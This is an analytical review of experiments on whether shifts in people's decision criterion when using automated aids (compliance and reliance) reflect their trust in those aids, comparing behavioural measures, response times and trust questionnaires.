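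To infer trust from a shifted criterion, a researcher needs three premises:

- People who trust an aid more follow it more.
- People who follow an aid more shift their criterion more.
- Nothing else shifts the criterion to the same degree.

There is decent evidence that people follow an aid more if they trust it, though the link is loose. Following an aid usually shifts the criterion, but people can also depend on an aid without changing their answers. Other factors have comparable effects on the criterion.

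Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, reviewed 30 ways of measuring trust and sorted them with a model that Mayer and colleagues published in 1995 for people in organisations. In the model, a person judges how able, principled and well-meaning the other party is. This judgement and the person's general tendency to trust lead to trust, a willingness to take a risk. Whether the person takes the risk also depends on how large it seems. Kohn and colleagues class compliance and reliance as risk-taking, which in the model follows trust and is distinct from it. They add that people can take the same risk without any trust, as a gamble on the odds.

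### Do people who trust an aid follow it more?

Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, conclude that trust ratings and reliance generally rise together, but the strength of the relationship varies widely. Three recent studies fit this description. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), people chose manoeuvres with advice from an aid that showed its confidence to one of two groups. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people checked facts with an AI. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* (2026) tested a new questionnaire on people who judged how urgently a patient needed care. The table compares their results with those of Wiczorek and Meyer, whose student participants sorted faulty products from intact ones.

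| Task | What people rated | What they did | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing manoeuvres | Trust in the aid | Complied with its advice | 0.59 and 0.67 |
| Checking facts | Trust in the AI | Agreed with its advice | 0.43 |
| Judging urgency of care | Trust in the advice | Moved towards advice they had disagreed with | 0.35 |
| Judging urgency of care | General propensity to trust | Moved towards advice they had disagreed with | 0.07 |
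| Sorting products | Trust in the aid after training | Reliance (criterion score) | 0.31 |
| Sorting products | Trust in the aid after training | Compliance (criterion score) | Not significant |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences in behaviour that the ratings account for. This share ranges from 10% for reliance in product sorting to 45% for one group choosing manoeuvres. People's attitude to the particular aid seems to be what matters. Their general propensity to trust accounts for almost none of the differences, and *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which it did not predict behaviour either.

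The correlation in product sorting is less informative than it looks, because it combines students who had different aids. Students trusted the aid that was right 90% of the time more than the one that was right 70% of the time (3.35 against 2.53 on a five-point scale), and used it more. Judging by the group means and standard deviations, this difference between the aids would by itself make trust correlate at about 0.25 with reliance and 0.19 with compliance, even if, among students with the same aid, the more trusting ones used it no more than the others. With 80 students, a correlation has to exceed about 0.22 to be significant, so the aids alone could explain why trust correlated significantly with reliance but not with compliance. Students may have used the more accurate aid more because they trusted it more, or they may have noticed its accuracy and adjusted their ratings and their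 answers separately.

Few researchers have correlated trust ratings with c itself. *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025) comes close, although it reports correlations with d' instead. In four experiments with 131 people in total, participants classified images alone and later with simulated AI advice, and rated their trust five times. The researchers calculated d' separately for cases in which the advice was right and cases in which it was wrong. The two values contain the criterion shift, because the definitions of c and d' imply that

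c after no alert − c after an alert = 0.5 × (d' when the advice is right − d' when it is wrong)

The left side equals compliance plus reliance. People who follow advice get more cases right when it is correct and more wrong when it is not, which widens the gap between the two values of d'. Among people with neutral instructions, d' was 1.5 higher with correct advice than when they worked alone, and about 0.7 lower with wrong advice. Compliance and reliance therefore add up to about 1.1, half the gap. People who reported more trust had both a larger rise and a larger fall, so their criteria must have shifted more. But the researchers averaged trust ratings from during and after the task, and people may have based those ratings on how often they had followed the AI.

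In *Effects of trust and perceived self-efficacy on aided judgement*, Zijlstra and Payne (2025) asked participants before the task how much they trusted similar systems. Participants at the University of Bath then judged spelling and grammar with help from a fictional text-editing aid, and the researchers measured bias as the propensity to accept its advice. Bias differed between people with more and less reliable aids. It also depended on prior trust, but people's belief in their own ability had no detectable effect. Scoring acceptance of advice probably helped reveal the effect of trust, since trust in an editing aid should make people accept its corrections without making them lean towards "error" or "no error" in general. However, in the wider series of experiments that includes this one, trust in similar systems affected performance less than the researchers had expected from the literature.

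### Does following an aid always shift the criterion?

Even when c is calculated separately for each of the aid's outputs, it misses some kinds of dependence because it reflects only the final answer. Someone who accepts alerts immediately gets the same c as someone who accepts the same alerts after checking everything.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, measured the checking. They had 32 students keep a drifting target in place with a joystick while watching a gauge that was hard to read. In half the trials the gauge went out of its safe range, and the students had to report it. One group had no aid. The other three had a voice alert that was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. In 80 trials, the alert prone to false alarms gave 32 false alarms and no misses, and the alert prone to misses gave 32 misses and no false alarms.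 The students knew which kind of error to expect.

| Aid | Correct alerts accepted | Time to respond to a correct alert |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 96% | 0.41 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 93% | 1.69 s |
| Prone to misses | 100% | 0.37 s |

Students with the false-alarm-prone aid complied with correct alerts almost as often as the others. But they took about four times as long to answer as those with the perfect aid, presumably because they read the gauge first. They also steered worse when the aid was silent, which suggests that they were watching the gauge then too.

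β did not differ significantly between the groups. Each group had only seven or eight students, so a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed, and a single β for all the cases would hide opposite shifts. Nevertheless, a researcher who used only β would have found no sign of a change that the response times show clearly.

Response times cannot simply replace the criterion as a measure of trust, because their interpretation depends on the task. Kohn and colleagues report that researchers treat a fast decision about advice as a sign of trust, since a doubtful person would stop to think. When the task is to react to events that the automation should have handled, researchers instead treat a slow response as a sign of trust, since a trusting person would not have been watching.

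### What else shifts the criterion?

The formula for an ideal user's criterion contains the base rate, the payoffs, the aid's accuracy and the user's own d', but no term for trust. A statistician who knew an aid's error rates but had no feelings about it would still shift the criterion a long way.

One could reply that trust in an aid just is the belief that it is accurate. On that view β is a better guide than c, because the same shift in c gives an alert more weight if the person's d' is higher. Multiplying compliance by d' gives the shift in ln β. If half the cases are signals, errors cost the same and the person is neutral when working alone, the result can be turned into the accuracy that the person seems to attribute to an alert:

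implied PPV = 1 / (1 + exp(−compliance × d'))

For a compliance of 0.8, the implied PPV is 69% if the person's d' is 1 and 92% if it is 3. The same formula with reliance in place of compliance gives the implied NPV.

The product-sorting experiment meets the conditions about base rates and payoffs. With the students' average unaided d' of 1.79, the group means give these rough values, shown beside the ratings of trust that students gave after the main trials:

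| Aid's PPV and NPV | Feedback | Implied PPV | Implied NPV | Trust (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Yes | 88% | 90% | 3.4 |
| 90% | No | 81% | 75% | 3.3 |
| 70% | Yes | 75% | 71% | 2.1 |
| 70% | No | 71% | 59% | 2.4 |

Students who learned after each answer whether they were right acted as if the aid were more accurate, but they did not say they trusted it more. Wiczorek and Meyer state in their abstract that feedback increased trust, but their results show no significant effect. They measured trust with a single question with five possible answers, which could miss a small increase. Still, feedback shifted the criterion substantially, while the average trust ratings hardly changed and the rating for the weaker aid fell slightly.

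The reason is unclear. Students reported more confidence in their decisions with feedback than without it, which counts against the idea that feedback made them rely more on the aid by making them less sure of themselves. But they were rating decisions they had made with the aid, so some of that confidence may have been in the aid. The results also fit poorly with the common hypothesis that people use an aid when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves. After training, students trusted the weaker aid much less than they trusted their own decisions (2.53 against 3.48), yet they later followed it to some extent. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that people treat an aid as a teammate whose contribution they feel they ought to use.

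Incentives can produce compliance too. Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton (2014), in *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, had 60 students operate a simulated drill that earned three minerals a second. An automated aid sounded a tone when a cart in a hidden window was supposedly ready, and students earned 100 minerals by switching to that window and responding to a full cart. Each student had one of four aids, which all had a d' of 2.32 but used different thresholds, giving hit rates from 67% to 91% and false-alarm rates from 3% to 15%.

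The students checked the cart after 94–99% of the tones, whichever aid they had, so the number of these checks depended mainly on the number of tones. Students whose aid missed more carts did not check significantly more often when there was no tone. Zuniga and colleagues reproduced this pattern with a computer model that learned only from rewards and had no component for trust or for explicit memories of the aid's errors.

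An almost perfect response rate looks like strong trust, but a false tone cost these students only a few seconds of drilling. Trust as Kohn and colleagues define it involves vulnerability, and the students had little to lose. The experiment collected no ratings of trust, so it cannot show whether attitudes differed between the groups. It does show that compliance can stay the same when the aid's errors change, if checking is cheap enough. (Readers should also know that the paper swaps the usual terms, with "reliance" for agreeing with an alert and "compliance" for agreeing when there is none.)

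Workload can also cause compliance. Kohn and colleagues point out that busy people may follow an aid they distrust because they have no time to do anything else. A positive compliance score can therefore have many causes other than trust, including workload and the statistical influences on c described earlier.

Conversely, the same behaviour can hide different attitudes. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (Stites, Matzen and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about any yes-or-no decision to rely on a system. One person may accept the system's advice because they think it is trustworthy, and another may accept it despite thinking it is not, but their answers look identical. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) likewise cites research in which people accepted AI advice despite reservations about the system.

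Stites and colleagues looked for a better measure of trust by recording the brain's electrical activity while people watched a simulated algorithm make mistakes. One late response to the mistakes was larger when the algorithm was right 90% of the time than when it was right 60%. The response was also smaller in people who reported more trust, but the paper reports this for only one condition, where the algorithm was biased and 60% reliable. This kind of response seems to reflect how surprising an error is, which depends on trust and on many other things.

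### Is there one trust or two?

Even if criterion shifts did reflect trust, it would be unclear whether they reflect one attitude to the aid or several. If people had a single attitude, any error that damaged it should lower both compliance and reliance. If they judged the aid's alerts and silence separately, as an ideal user would, false alarms should lower only compliance, and misses should lower only reliance.

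Dixon and colleagues' results fall between these two predictions. False alarms slowed students' responses to alerts and seemed to make them watch the gauge when the aid was silent. Misses led to closer monitoring but did not slow responses to alerts. So false alarms seemed to damage both compliance and reliance, while misses seemed to damage only reliance.

Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that this asymmetry does not rule out a single kind of trust behind both compliance and reliance. False alarms might lower trust a lot and misses only a little, and a small drop might affect reliance more than compliance. A crossover, in which one aid produces lower compliance but higher reliance than another, would be stronger evidence for two processes. A single kind of trust cannot explain a crossover, because the aid that people trusted less should produce both lower compliance and lower reliance.

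*Examining single- and multiple-process theories of trust in automation* (Rice, 2009) found a pattern of this kind. Participants used aids that were between 55% and 100% reliable to search aerial photographs for weapons. False alarms lowered compliance a lot and reliance somewhat, while misses lowered reliance a lot and compliance somewhat. *Providing Evidence of a Multiple-Process Model of Trust in Automation* (Rice and Hunt, 2009) compared four models on a similar task and concluded that only a multiple-process model explained the behaviour.

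The answers Dixon and colleagues recorded also show a crossover. Students accepted fewer correct alerts from the false-alarm-prone aid than from the miss-prone one (93% against 100%), but they agreed more often with its correct silences (92% against 82%). Their steering during silence, however, was no better with the false-alarm-prone aid. Whether false alarms or misses damage reliance more may therefore depend on whether researchers look at answers or at attention.

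The existence of two processes does not imply two kinds of trust. A person who believes that an aid's alerts are usually wrong and its silence is usually right has two beliefs about its accuracy, but may still have one overall attitude to it. Similarly, one can believe that a friend is good at recommending films but bad at recommending restaurants.

### Why would false alarms damage reliance?

A common explanation for the asymmetry is that false alarms are more noticeable than misses. An operator who hears an alarm and finds nothing wrong knows at once that the aid has failed, but may never find out about a miss. False alarms could therefore make the aid seem unreliable in general. In support of this, Rice and McCarley (2011), in *Effects of response bias and judgment framing on operator use*, found the same asymmetry, but it shrank when the aid did not present its false alarms as explicit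 messages.

Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler tested the explanation in the experiment for which they defined the two criterion scores. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of nine digits, and half of the grids contained a 3. Before each grid, the aid showed either a red "target" cue or a green "no target" cue. After each answer, students learned whether it was correct, so the aid's misses were as easy to notice as its false alarms.

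For two groups of 15 students, the PPV was 90% and the NPV was either 75% or 95%. This difference in NPV had no significant effect on compliance. For the other two groups, the NPV was 90% and the PPV was either 75% or 95%. An ideal user would have relied on the green cue equally in both groups, because it was right equally often. But the students relied on it much more when the PPV was 95%. When the PPV was 75%, their reliance was not significantly above zero.

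The asymmetry thus appeared even though both kinds of error were equally visible, which counts against the simple version of the salience explanation. Some doubt remains because the groups were small and a block of 100 grids contained only four or five targets that the aid missed. The researchers say their sample was too small to conclude that NPV has no influence on compliance.

They suggest that people may pay more attention to alerts even when other messages are equally visible, or may be more afraid of missing a target than of raising a false alarm. For the second idea they cite an experiment by Gérard and Manzey (2010), in which compliance fell by about 25% when the PPV went from 90% to 70%, and reliance fell by a similar amount when the NPV went only from 98% to 93%. The fall in reliance may have been a sensible response rather than an overreaction to a few misses. The ideal criterion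 depends on the logarithm of the odds that the aid is right. At a fixed base rate, the drop in PPV lowers this by 1.35 and the drop in NPV lowers it by 1.31, so we would expect people who weighed the evidence sensibly to change their behaviour by roughly similar amounts.

Self-reported trust may show the reverse asymmetry. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* (2025) summarises earlier research as showing that false alarms typically reduce trust less than misses do. If that is right, false alarms do more damage than misses to compliance and reliance, but typically less damage to trust.

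Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler also calculated compliance and reliance from response times and from ratings of confidence, by comparing answers with and without a cue. The students did two blocks with the aid, and the three measures disagreed about how their behaviour changed:

| Measure | Compliance, first to second aided block | Reliance when the PPV was higher |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Rose | Higher |
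| Response time | Fell (answers 0.52 s faster with a cue, then 0.29 s) | Higher (0.94 s faster instead of 0.42 s) |
| Confidence | Fell (0.46 points higher with a cue, then 0.00) | No difference |

The researchers say that compliance increased over time on both the criterion and response times, but in their results it increased on the criterion and decreased on response times. Practice could explain the mismatch, because students who have become quicker on their own have less time to gain from a cue. If all three measures reflected the same trust, it would have to have risen and fallen over the same period.

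### Is trust the right thing to measure?

A defender of c can answer that safety depends on what people do. If a screener lets a bomb through because the scanner was silent, the passengers are in the same danger whether the screener trusted the scanner, was tired or was following a rule. A manager who wants to predict how often this will happen under the same conditions will learn more from the screener's answers than from a trust questionnaire.

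The attitude matters when conditions change. If a screener searches every flagged bag because the rules require it, they may stop when the rules are relaxed, while a screener who trusts the alerts will probably keep searching. Attitudes may also be related to how people reach their answers. In *Show me the evidence*, people who trusted the AI more tended to use the underlying evidence less (r = −0.29). One participant with little trust said they "had to check what it claimed".

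Questionnaires are also a weak standard for judging c. Kohn and colleagues found that researchers most often measured trust in automation with a scale they had made up themselves, typically a single question. Asking people during a task interrupts it, and asking afterwards relies on memory. The most widely used published scale, a 12-item checklist from 2000, tends to produce overly positive answers and is less sensitive than some others. Researchers also disagree about whether distrust is the opposite of trust or a separate attitude. In the study of health advice, distrust predicted behaviour less well than trust did (r = −0.19 against 0.35).

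A trust scale may not measure trust. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports the same correlation between scale scores and following the AI's advice (0.425) as *Show me the evidence*, with the same standard error of the regression. But it describes the scale as a measure of "subjective reliance", while the earlier paper calls it "subjective trust". If the scale measures reliance, the correlation shows that people who say they rely on the AI tend to do so, which tells us little about whether an attitude caused the behaviour. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) found that the 12 items of an established scale agree closely with one another, but they could do so and still measure something other than trust.

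Kohn and colleagues recommend that researchers collect both behaviour and ratings, and give people something to lose if the aid is wrong. Together, the two measures can distinguish cases that have the same c. If compliance is high but rated trust is low, there may be other explanations, such as a rule, a heavy workload or an easy way of checking. If both rise when the aid's accuracy has not changed, trust is a more plausible explanation, especially if the ratings came before the behaviour.
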